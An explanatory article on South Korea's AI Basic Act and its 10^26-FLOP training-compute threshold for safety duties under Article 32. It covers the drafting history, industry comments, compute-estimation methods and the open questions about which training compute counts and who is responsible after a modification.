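# The training-compute threshold in South Korea's AI Basic Act

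## The Act and the quantity it measures

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 places safety duties on developers of AI systems trained with a very large amount of computation. A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), added up over the whole of training. A FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. If a system reaches the threshold and also meets two conditions in the decree about its technology and its risks, its developer must assess and reduce the risks, prepare for safety accidents, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Developers of systems below the threshold have no duties under Article 32, though other articles may still apply to them.

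The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024. Its title is translated into English as both "Basic Act" and "Framework Act". CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "framework" to follow a Korean style guide, but its translator's note gives "basic" as the more literal word. Much of the Act is industrial policy. In the English list of articles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), provisions on start-ups, AI clusters and data centres come before the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness, which contains Article 32. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, the law professor Park (2026) describes the Act as the world's first "horizontal" AI law to take full effect, meaning one that applies the same rules across sectors and uses.

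### The order of the rules

The number 10^26 is not in the Act. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's account of the drafts the ministry released in September 2025, describes four layers of rules, each adding detail to the one above: the Act, the presidential decree, ministerial notices, and guidelines. The Act and the decree bind businesses, as will the notice on safety once the ministry adopts it. The guidelines are not binding, but the ministry intends them to shape how businesses comply.

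The threshold is set in the decree, which the government can amend without a vote in the National Assembly, although only the Assembly can change the Act itself. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the government promulgated the decree (No. 36053) on 21 January 2026, the day before it and the Act took effect, and revised it on 20 July 2026 to work out the details of amendments to the Act. The threshold was still 10^26 a month after the revision.

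The third layer was incomplete for at least the first seven months. Article 32 requires the minister to issue a notice on how to carry out the safety duties (the safety notice), and this was still a draft on 24 August 2026. That day the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, sent the ministry its comments on the draft. Its opinion, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), described the coming rules as binding and asked the ministry to delay them until a study group had finished reviewing the Act.

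The wording of the Act supports BSA's view that the notice will bind. Under Article 34, the minister publishes detailed measures for high-impact AI, a separate category, and "may recommend" that businesses follow them. Under Article 32, the minister determines and announces the methods, with no mention of recommending them. For now, developers have a binding duty and a binding threshold, but only non-binding guidelines on how to carry out the duty. Whether the notice binds also matters for the threshold, because the draft contains rules on which computation to count.

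### Three categories, one of which depends on size

The Act regulates three kinds of AI. Article 2 defines two of them, generative AI and high-impact AI. It does not define the third, which Article 32 identifies by the amount of computation used in training. This third kind is usually called high-performance AI, but Park calls it "frontier AI", and *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration's guide for American exporters, uses "large-scale advanced AI".

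| Category | What puts a system in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | It produces text, sound, images, video or other output by imitating the structure of its input data | Tell users in advance that the service runs on AI; label the output (Article 31) |
| High-impact AI | It operates in a listed field, such as energy, medical devices, hiring or loan assessment, and may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights | Tell users in advance (Article 31); manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep a human in charge (Article 34) |
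| High-performance AI | Its training compute reaches the level in the decree, and it meets the decree's two further conditions | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for accidents, report to the ministry (Article 32) |

DIGITIMES reported that a professor at Hanyang University sorted the three categories in much the same way, with high-impact AI defined by field of application, high-performance AI by volume of computation, and generative AI by function. The volume of computation therefore doesn't determine whether a model is high-impact or generative. A small model that scores loan applications can be high-impact AI because Article 2 lists loan assessment, and an image generator is generative AI however little computation its training took. Conversely, training a model with 10^26 FLOP does not by itself make it high-impact AI.

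The categories can overlap. A very large language model that a company offers as a chatbot is generative AI, and it is also high-performance AI if it meets all the decree's conditions. If the company sells the same model to banks as a tool for deciding loans, the high-impact rules may also apply. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center think tank in Washington, lists this double burden among the law's sources of confusion, along with the introduction of the term "high-performance", which is so close to "high-impact".

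Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that, in the government's view, no domestic service yet belonged in the high-impact category when the Act took effect, because the government reserves the label for fully automated systems. Self-driving vehicles at level 4 or above, which need no human driver within set conditions, could be among the first to qualify.

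### What Article 32 leaves to the decree

Article 32 has three paragraphs. In Park's translation, the first covers any AI system whose "cumulative amount of computation for learning" meets or exceeds a standard set by the presidential decree. An AI business must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout such a system's life, and set up risk management that monitors and responds to safety accidents. The second paragraph requires the business to submit the results to the minister, and the third requires the minister to specify the methods in a notice.

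The Assembly decided what to measure and left the government to set the threshold. Article 24(1) of the decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP in its first item and adds the conditions on technology and risk in the next two.

Article 32 refers to an AI *system*, but training compute is primarily a property of a *model*, the trained program at a system's core. BSA points out that a single large language model can sit inside hundreds of different systems, such as translation applications and chatbots, and it asked the ministry to state that the duties attach to the model. The request makes sense because all those systems share the same training, so training compute alone can't be used to distinguish a risky system from a harmless one.

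### A count of operations

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, a kind of scientific notation with a string of digits and an exponent. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. To train a model, a developer feeds it data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to shrink the error. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in repeating this process a huge number of times.

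The total is "cumulative", so if a developer trains a model for two months, stops, and later trains it further, both periods count. The draft safety notice would include all computation related to training, including preparing data and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on narrower material. It would also let developers leave out computation that did not materially improve the model, a phrase that BSA found too vague. The computation a trained model uses to answer users is not "for learning".

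Several English accounts of the Act get the unit wrong. Lee gives the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations *per second*, and a footnote in the paper defines FLOPs as a measure of a processor's speed. An English translation of the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release of 12 November 2025, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, also uses "per second" in the main text, but the attachment gives a plain number of operations. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 a cumulative workload of 10^26 "FLOPS", with the capital S that usually stands for "per second".

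The Act's threshold measures the total number of floating-point operations used to train a model. The statute clearly means a total because it refers to compute that accumulates over a training run, and a speed cannot accumulate. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, correctly gives the threshold as a cumulative compute of at least 10^26 floating-point operations. The two quantities are easy to confuse because FLOPs, the plural of FLOP, looks almost identical to FLOPS, the unit engineers have long used for computer speed.

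The number would also be implausible as a speed. A modern AI chip can sustain about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in training, so a machine running at 10^26 FLOP per second would need about 250 billion chips, and no developer would ever fall under Article 32.

### From a model's size to its training compute

For most language models a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute from two facts about the model:

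C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens processed in training. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. If the developer trains the model on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a training step. When a token passes through the model, each parameter in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how to reduce the error. This takes about twice as many operations, or 4 FLOP, because it requires one calculation for the signals passing between layers and another for the parameters themselves. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

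Take a model that uses 400 billion parameters per token, with 42 trillion tokens of training:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP

It is just over the Korean threshold. A model with 1 trillion active parameters also reaches the threshold if it is trained on about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with 100 billion reaches it at about 167 trillion tokens. Doubling both the parameters and the data quadruples the compute.

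The formula counts only active parameters. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parts. Such a model might have 2 trillion parameters, of which 400 billion are active for any one token. Entering the advertised total in the formula would overstate the training compute by a factor of five.

The estimate leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. It is also less accurate when a model learns by trial and error from its own answers, because generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and the developer may discard many of the answers. These limits don't matter for a model far above or below 10^26 FLOP, but the worked example above exceeds the threshold by less than one percent, so its result would depend on the counting rules.

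### From chips to training compute

A developer can also calculate the same total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run and the FLOP each chip actually completes per second. That rate is well below the advertised peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training. At 40 percent of that peak, its effective rate is about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

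At this rate 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time. For a single chip that is nearly 8,000 years. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so a developer who wants to finish in that time needs about 29,000 chips:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

With 100,000 chips at the same rate, the training run would take 29 days. Faster chips would shorten it further without changing the number of operations, so better hardware does not by itself move a developer closer to the threshold or further from it.

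The ministry's guidance covers both routes. According to Baker Botts, the draft safety guidelines of September 2025 list three ways of measuring cumulative compute: theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical methods, and hardware logs. The 6 × N × D formula is an example of theoretical estimation, and outsiders can use it whenever a developer publishes the sizes of its model and training data. Normally, only the developer has access to the logs.

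## How the ministry arrived at 10^26

When the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, Article 32 did not specify the compute threshold. The ministry had nearly thirteen months to set one before the Act took effect. It had settled on 10^26 FLOP by September 2025 and kept that figure in every later draft. It did change the wording around the figure, most importantly in the final month.

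| Date | Step | State of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | The Assembly passes the Act | Training compute is the measure; the level is blank |
| 8 September 2025 | The ministry presents draft rules to a presidential committee | Compute, advanced technology and serious risk all appear |
| 17 September 2025 | The ministry briefs the press and releases draft notices and guidelines | 10^26 |
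| 12 November to 22 December 2025 | Formal comment period on the draft decree | 10^26 in Article 23; the other two conditions in the draft safety notice |
| 21 January 2026 | The President signs Decree No. 36053 | 10^26 and both conditions in Article 24(1) |

### From the Assembly to the first draft

Complaints about missing detail began within a week of the vote. On 31 December 2024, the Korea Internet Corporations Association, an industry body, published a paper arguing that companies could not tell whether the Act applied to them. The paper's main example, according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, was high-impact AI, which the Act defines by "significant" effects on people without specifying how large an effect must be. The association also objected that Korea was following Europe's style of regulation while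 the United States and Japan left companies more freedom.

Civil-society groups, by contrast, made a joint submission to the ministry asking for a broader high-impact category, more safeguards, and places in the drafting work for people they had recommended. *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025), a summary from the regulatory news service MLex, describes the submission.

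The ministry drafted the rules with a task force of more than 80 private-sector experts and collected opinions in 74 meetings, an official said in Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The newspaper did not name the experts, and it is unclear whether any of them came from the civil-society groups' list.

On 8 September 2025 the ministry took the result to the National AI Strategy Committee, a new presidential body. The newspaper's account of that day gives no figure. It describes systems with "a certain level of training data", which must be a mistake, since Article 32 refers to computation. It also mentions advanced technology and possible serious effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. So all three parts of the eventual test were in the ministry's plan from the first public draft.

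Newspapers reported the number on 17 September, when Kim Kyungman, the ministry's director for AI policy, briefed reporters in Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that the safety duties would apply to models with a cumulative workload of at least 10^26 operations. It added that no Korean or foreign model yet met the standard, but that the government expected some would soon.

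In September the government planned to open formal comment in October and finish the decree by the end of the year, but it missed both dates. The 40-day comment period opened on 12 November. By then, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*, the draft reflected the views of industry, civic groups, experts and other ministries. The Ministry of Science and ICT said it had consulted government bodies including the Financial Services Commission, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety and the privacy regulator, which oversee fields where high-impact AI operates. Those talks produced a rule that a business obeying an equivalent law in its own sector need not repeat the work under the AI Basic Act. The ministry's account does not connect the talks with the compute threshold.

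The November draft changed the rules on labelling AI output, which drew new objections. It left the threshold as it was.

### Where the other two conditions stood

The September text of the threshold article is available in English because CCIA (2025), a submission from the Computer & Communications Industry Association in Washington, reproduced it with proposed edits. Under this article, Article 23 of the draft decree, a system had to both reach 10^26 FLOP and meet "standards publicly notified by the Minister of Science and ICT". The minister was to set those standards by considering how far AI technology had developed and how much risk it posed. The minister's notice would also explain how to calculate training compute.

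So the draft decree contained the number but left the content of the other two conditions to Article 3(2) of the draft safety notice, which BSA quoted in its December 2025 submission. To meet them, a system had to use the most advanced technology found in current AI systems and carry a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

This arrangement gave the minister considerable discretion, because a minister can change a notice without a new presidential decree. Under the draft, the minister could not have imposed duties on systems below 10^26, but could have rewritten the conditions that decided which systems above it had duties.

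Lawyers read the drafts differently. Baker Botts described the duties as covering systems above 10^26 "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which would have let the ministry cover smaller models. The text that CCIA reproduced does not support this reading, because it joins the two requirements with "and". In its November summary, the ministry also described risk factors as something it could add to the compute level.

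The final decree sets out both conditions itself, and the International Trade Administration lists all three criteria in its account of the rules in force. The ministry must have moved the two conditions from the draft notice into the decree very late, because BSA still located them in the notice on 22 December and the President signed the decree on 21 January (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, 2026).

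CCIA had asked for this change in October, arguing that the definition belonged in a binding text. The ministry may also have reasoned that conditions deciding whether a developer has any duties fit better in the decree than in a notice on how to carry out those duties.

### The ministry's reasons

In its press release of 12 November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT explained the number in one sentence, citing advances in AI technology and regulatory trends overseas, with the American figure of 10^26 as the example. An attachment gives the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act (10^25) and California's frontier AI law (10^26).

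The newspaper report of the September briefing gives a more specific source, saying the Korean standard "reflects the U.S. national security memorandum". This is almost certainly a mistake. The Biden administration issued a National Security Memorandum on AI in October 2024, but that document defines frontier models by their performance on benchmarks and similar tests and sets no training-compute threshold.

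The American document that contains 10^26 is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The number was to apply only until the Secretary defined the technical conditions. The order is easy to confuse with the memorandum because it called for the memorandum and based its reporting rule on a national-security statute, the Defense Production Act.

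President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, almost eight months before the ministry presented its draft, so the "U.S. standard" in the press release was no longer a federal rule. California's law cannot have been the original model, because the governor signed it on 29 September 2025, three weeks after the draft went to the committee, but it gave the ministry an enacted American law to cite in November. Most likely, the task force took the number from the executive order or the discussion that followed it, and the ministry later found further support in California's law.

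The ministry knew of the European threshold of 10^25, which appears in its own attachment, and the September report calls the Korean standard less strict than the European one. But none of the drafts uses 10^25 as the Korean threshold, and neither the press release nor the report of the briefing describes a choice between 10^25 and 10^26 or mentions any other candidate. It is unknown whether the task force debated alternatives in its 74 meetings.

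A model with 100 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and would need about 170 trillion to reach 10^26. The higher threshold fits the ministry's stated approach of putting promotion first and imposing only the minimum necessary regulation, though the ministry did not give this as a reason for choosing it.

The press release does not explain how the pace of the technology led to a threshold of 10^26. Presumably the ministry saw that the largest training runs were growing and wanted a threshold that only the newest models would meet. The remark in September that no model yet met the standard, but that some soon would, is consistent with this.

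This is a weak argument for a fixed number. If training runs keep growing, ordinary models will also pass 10^26 and become subject to the duties. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so some very capable models will stay below the threshold. Industry critics stressed both points.

### What the trade associations asked for

*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, listed "blunt regulatory triggers" among the flaws for the National Assembly to correct. Two trade associations addressed the ministry directly and in more detail.

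CCIA conceded in October 2025 that the safety duties were "not onerous" and matched what companies already did voluntarily, but it objected to using training compute to decide who had to meet them. It cited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considered comparable to models Korea would regulate but that would be exempt because it was trained with less compute.

DeepSeek-V3 does fall below the Korean threshold. Its technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or one thirtieth of the threshold. That is also about a third of the EU's 10^25, so lowering the Korean threshold to the EU's level would not have covered the model. The example is therefore evidence against compute thresholds in general more than against the ministry's choice of 10^26.

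CCIA also warned that the threshold could conflict with Korea's commitments at the World Trade Organization and under its free trade agreement with the United States, because it expected the threshold to affect mostly American developers and spare their Korean and Chinese competitors. The threshold is the same for developers of every nationality, so this objection depends on the fact that American companies were training the largest models. A lower threshold might have covered more Chinese and Korean models, but CCIA wanted the ministry to judge systems by their capabilities instead of by compute.

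If the ministry kept the threshold, CCIA wanted it to apply to models instead of systems, because several systems built on one model would otherwise each need a risk assessment. It also asked that the threshold cover only original base models, not versions fine-tuned from them. Finally, it asked the ministry to state all three criteria in the decree and review the number periodically with industry experts.

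BSA made its first submission on 2 October 2025 and its second on 22 December, the last day of the formal comment period. In the December letter, BSA described the first submission as a request for more detail and clearer guidance, and said the new letter restated its existing positions and added comments on new duties. On Article 23, BSA asked the ministry to attach the duties to models, to move away from compute as the criterion, and to create a procedure for developers to show that their models posed no risk of widespread and serious harm. Developers would submit test results and technical documents for the ministry to review. BSA noted that this would bring Korea closer to the EU's AI Act.

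The Act defines high-impact AI separately, by how a system is used, so BSA was wrong to argue that a compute threshold assumes every model trained with heavy compute is high-impact. BSA also warned that a shifting threshold would make investment hard to plan, especially for small and medium-sized companies, but no small company is planning a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Whether the duties attach to models or to systems matters to small companies. If they attach to each system, a start-up that builds a translation service on somebody else's very large model might have duties too. BSA and CCIA had the stronger argument on this point, because the start-up did none of the training.

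### What the final text gave them

On 24 December, two days after the comment period closed, the ministry named safety duties as one of five issues that had drawn many comments and requests for amendment. The others were the definition of AI businesses, transparency, the procedure for confirming high-impact AI, and the duties of businesses that provide it. The ministry promised only minor amendments to the decree and said it would try to reflect the main comments in later notices and guidelines, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025). *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025), also from MLex, reported that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the regulatory duties.

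| Request on the threshold | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop training compute as a criterion | CCIA, BSA | Refused; 10^26 stayed |
| Apply the duties to models instead of systems | CCIA, BSA | Not granted; Article 32 still refers to systems |
| State all three criteria in the decree | CCIA | Granted, in Article 24(1) |
| Leave out fine-tuned versions of a base model | CCIA | Open; the draft safety notice of 2026 counts fine-tuning towards the total |
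| Review the number periodically | CCIA | The government revised the decree in July 2026 and left the number alone |
| Let developers show that a model poses no serious risk | BSA | Partly met; risk is a condition, but Article 32 provides no review procedure |

The ministry probably had no power to grant the two requests at the top of the table, because the Act itself settles both points and a decree cannot override it. CCIA's proposed wording has this problem because it changes "systems" to "models" in a phrase that the draft decree was quoting from the Act. ITIF, however, had addressed its complaint about triggers to the Assembly, which can amend Article 32.

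The ministry was free to create a review procedure like the one BSA wanted. It had already designed one for high-impact AI, under which a business can ask whether its product falls into that category and the ministry generally answers within 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. A developer that passes 10^26 can argue that its system doesn't meet the risk condition, but Article 32 gives it no comparable way to get a ruling in advance.

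The promise to address comments in later documents was still unfulfilled for the safety notice eight months later, when BSA was commenting on another draft.

### Korean reactions

Korean critics focused on other parts of the decree. Sangeun Lee (2025) reported in the Korean business daily Hankyung that civil-society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while people in the industry said it would make Korean AI less competitive (*Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*).

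The groups objected to the narrow definition of high-impact AI, the lack of duties for organisations that only use it, such as hospitals and banks, and the delay in fines. One of their examples was the robotic patrol dogs that Hyundai Steel had deployed at a plant in Dangjin, which critics saw as a tool for watching workers. The draft rules would probably not have counted the dogs as high-impact AI. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, pointed out that the Korean Act, unlike EU law, bans no uses of AI outright. The article reports no objection to 10^26 from either side, and neither does the previous year's press account of the internet companies' association's paper.

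The simplest explanation is that the threshold placed no burden on Korean companies at the time. The government said in September that no Korean model met the standard. The rules on high-impact AI, by contrast, could apply immediately to any Korean company selling software for hiring or loan assessment.

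## The three conditions a system must meet

A developer has duties under Article 32 only if its system meets all three conditions in Article 24(1) of the decree:

1. The compute used to train the system adds up to at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. The developer builds and operates the system with state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. The system carries a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

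BSA described the conditions this way in August 2026. Andrew Eichen, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also reads the test as requiring all three. A model trained with five times the threshold compute is therefore exempt if it poses no serious risk, and a dangerous model is exempt if its training took 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The July 2026 revision of the decree (No. 36506) did not change the three conditions. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft revision, describes changes on other subjects. The draft added job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region to the "vulnerable groups" whose views the government must hear on AI policy. It also created a procedure for confirming which AI products public buyers should consider first. On 16 September, eight weeks after the revision, 윤's *불 붙는 美 'AI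 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (2026) listed the same three conditions as current law.

### What the conditions mean and who applies them

Only the compute condition is numerical. The "state-of-the-art" condition does not specify a benchmark, a ranking or a date. The 2025 draft notice referred to the most advanced technology found in current AI systems, so the standard presumably changes as the field advances, and a system that meets it one year may fail it the next. It is also unclear whether "state-of-the-art" refers to methods or results. Read literally, the condition covers a mediocre model built with the newest methods, because it concerns the technology used in a system and not how well the system performs.

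The draft safety notice comes closest to defining the risk condition, since it defines "risk" for the purposes of the safety duties. The September 2025 version covered only technically foreseeable cases, according to another law firm's summary, Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025). The definition BSA quotes from the 2026 draft has no such limit and combines the likelihood that a system will violate someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights with the severity of the potential harm.

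BSA points out that the fundamental rights protected by the Korean constitution include equality, choice of occupation, privacy, expression and property. Almost any popular chatbot could affect one of these, so the condition is limited mainly by the words "broad and serious", which don't specify a number of people or an amount of harm.

BSA's Korean text lists life, physical safety "and" fundamental rights, while Eichen writes "or". If a system had to threaten all three, one that exposed the private messages of millions of people but injured nobody would be exempt. The draft notice uses "or" in its definition of risk, which suggests that the ministry does not intend to require a threat to all three.

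The developer applies the test first and cannot get an advance ruling from the ministry. If it concludes that its system is exempt, Article 32 does not require it to report that conclusion. If it decides that the system meets the test, Eichen reports, it has three months from that decision to submit its results, so a slow decision postpones the deadline. The ministry can disagree with a developer, but only by opening an investigation.

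The two added conditions also raise a question about the decree's authority, because the Assembly asked the government only to set a level of compute, and neither condition concerns compute. One could argue that the decree exempts systems the Assembly meant to cover. Developers have no reason to argue this, since the extra conditions can only free them from duties, so a challenge would have to come from someone else.

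### Which computation counts

In August 2026 the safety notice was still a draft, and only the ministry's non-binding safety guidelines dealt with how to count training compute. A draft of those guidelines covered when to measure the total, what to include and how to calculate it, according to Bae, Kim & Lee.

The draft safety notice would make part of this binding. Its clause on "training-related" computation, as BSA quotes it, lists only data preprocessing and fine-tuning, with an exception for computation that did not materially improve the model. How it applies to the rest of modern training has to be inferred.

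| Computation | Likely treatment under the draft notice | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first long run on general data | Counts | Whether failed or abandoned runs count |
| Fine-tuning | Counts, by name | How small a contribution is too small to matter |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks | Counts as training | Whether attempts that the developer discards count |
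| Generating synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model | Probably counts | Whether "preprocessing" includes creating data |
| Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher" | The student's own training counts | Whether running the teacher counts, and whether the teacher's own training does |
| Merging, which combines the parameters of several models | Unclear | Whether to add up the training of all the models |

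These gaps can involve large amounts of computation. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning, and the developer trains it on 5 trillion of those. Generation takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and training takes 1.2 × 10^25. Leaving out all the generation would more than halve the total, but the developer would find it hard to argue that generation contributed nothing, since the model learns from those attempts. It would have a better case for leaving out the three quarters of the tokens it discarded, though even failed attempts can help by showing which answers score badly.

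Whether a distilled model reaches the threshold can depend entirely on the counting rule. For example, training a teacher model with 1 trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold. The teacher then generates 20 trillion tokens of text, and the developer uses them to train a student model with 100 billion active parameters.

| What the developer counts | Total for the student |
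|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| That, plus running the teacher to write the text | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Both, plus the teacher's original training | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The middle row fits the draft best. Writing the text is "training-related" because the developer does it only to train the student, but the teacher's original training is not, because it was done for another system. On that reading the student is below the threshold, even if it can do most of what the teacher can. The last row would put the student above the threshold, but it would also bring in every small model that learned from a very large one, including models meant to run on a phone. The risk condition would then have to determine which of these models are covered.

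Merging raises a similar problem. Suppose two teams start from the same base model, trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and each trains its own copy with a further 2.5 × 10^25, bringing each copy to 8.5 × 10^25. A developer then averages the two copies' parameters, which takes a trivial amount of computation. Counting all the computation behind the merged model once gives 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. Adding the two copies' totals gives 1.7 × 10^26 but counts the base model twice. The word "cumulative" in Article 32 supports the figure of 1.1 × 10^26, though the draft clause does not mention merging.

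The date of measurement also matters. A developer that plans to use 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days, at a steady rate, would pass the threshold on day 80. Article 32 requires risk management throughout a system's life, which supports measuring early. But the model is still unfinished on day 80, so the developer may not be able to tell whether it meets the risk condition.

Other legislators face the same difficulty. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting the cost and compute of development. It cites laws and proposals from the European Union, California, New York and Michigan as examples of those that base duties on either measure.

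### Who is responsible after a modification

Companies often build on each other's models, so the compute behind a model can come from several companies. According to BSA, the draft safety notice places the Article 32 duties on the developer of a system that meets the test and on any AI business whose "substantial modification" makes an exempt system meet it. That business takes on all the duties, and the original developer has none if its model was below the threshold.

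The draft does not define a substantial modification. Eichen gives examples:

- retraining at least a third of the parameters;
- fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risk profile;
- changing the architecture;
- integrating the system with high-impact AI;
- changing the deployment environment in a way that expands the system's use.

The word "retaining" in Eichen's article, used of a third of the parameters, must be a mistake for "retraining", since keeping parameters is not a modification. BSA complains that the draft notice does not specify which changes are substantial, so the one-third figure presumably comes from the ministry's guidelines and is not binding.

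The share of parameters changed is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter slightly, so it exceeds the one-third mark even when it uses little compute. Fine-tuning a model with 400 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens of new text takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold. Developers can also freeze the original parameters and train a small set of added ones, often less than one percent of the total. With enough data, this can change a model's behaviour far more, but it would stay below the mark. The European Commission's guidance on modified models also uses one third, but as a share of the original training compute, which at least reflects the amount of further training.

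Several of Eichen's examples involve no training. Connecting a model to a power grid adds nothing to its training compute, but it could create a risk that the model did not pose before. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and reasonably concludes that it poses no broad and serious risk. An engineering firm then builds the model into software that controls the electricity supply. The combined system may meet all three conditions, and under the draft the engineering firm would have all the duties for a model it did not train. A small company is much more likely to become responsible in this way than by adding compute.

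### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and licenses it to a second company, which trains it further with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, ten percent above the threshold. If the further-trained model also meets the technology and risk conditions, the second company has all the Article 32 duties, although it used only 27 percent of the training compute, and the original developer has none.

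The second company first has to find out that it has crossed the threshold. It knows that it used 3 × 10^25 FLOP itself, but it can calculate the total only if the original developer discloses either its training compute or the number of active parameters and training tokens. The second company might also argue that some of its own training did not improve the model. To get back below 10^26 FLOP, it would have to exclude more than 1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over a third of its own training compute.

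If a company that fine-tunes another developer's model crosses the threshold, it must identify and assess risks over the system's whole life, including the first stage of training. BSA objects that fine-tuning does not give the company access to the model's training data, architecture, test results or a list of its known limitations. The company would therefore have to document how the model was made with less information than the original developer has.

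The result is even odder with three companies. Suppose the second company stops at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and a third adds 6 × 10^24. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, and the third company has all the duties although it did only six percent of the training.

BSA asked the ministry to limit a modifying business's duties to the risks from its own changes. This would be fairer to that business, but nobody would then have to assess the risks from the first 8 × 10^25 FLOP. BSA also asked that the original developer not be automatically responsible for risks from later changes. Requiring the original developer to hand over its test results would help fill the gap, but BSA's opinion does not propose this.

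Such cases will probably be rare. A further 3 × 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 8,700 H100 chips for 100 days. Routine fine-tuning takes far less compute. For a model with 400 billion active parameters, fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.0024 percent of the threshold. BSA describes fine-tuning as a routine activity and worries that companies cannot tell when it triggers the duties, but fine-tuning on this scale could push a model across the threshold only if the model was already almost exactly at 10^26 FLOP.

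### Compute as a trigger

ITIF argues that compute "is not a reliable predictor of risk" and wants the Assembly to remove it from Article 32. Oversight would instead depend on how systems perform in the real world. The AI Safety Research Institute, a body under the ministry, would test deployed models in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and incidents, and publish its findings.

ITIF is right that the amount of training is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, far below the threshold. Distillation can have the same effect as soon as a large model exists to act as the teacher. Growing training runs cause the opposite error, because harmless models end up over the threshold.

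The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can make a good estimate of its training compute in advance, because it has to decide how many chips to use and for how long before training starts. A test of abilities can't be run until there is a model to test, and its result depends on how hard the testers try. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold excludes small companies without the need for a special exemption. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips would cost about 140 million dollars.

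*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes such thresholds as imperfect but "currently one of the best options available" for identifying potentially high-risk models and triggering further scrutiny. On this view, the threshold is a filter that selects models for closer review, and the review determines how risky they are. A filter can be crude as long as its mistakes do little harm, and ITIF's objection is much weaker against a filter than against a final judgement about risk.

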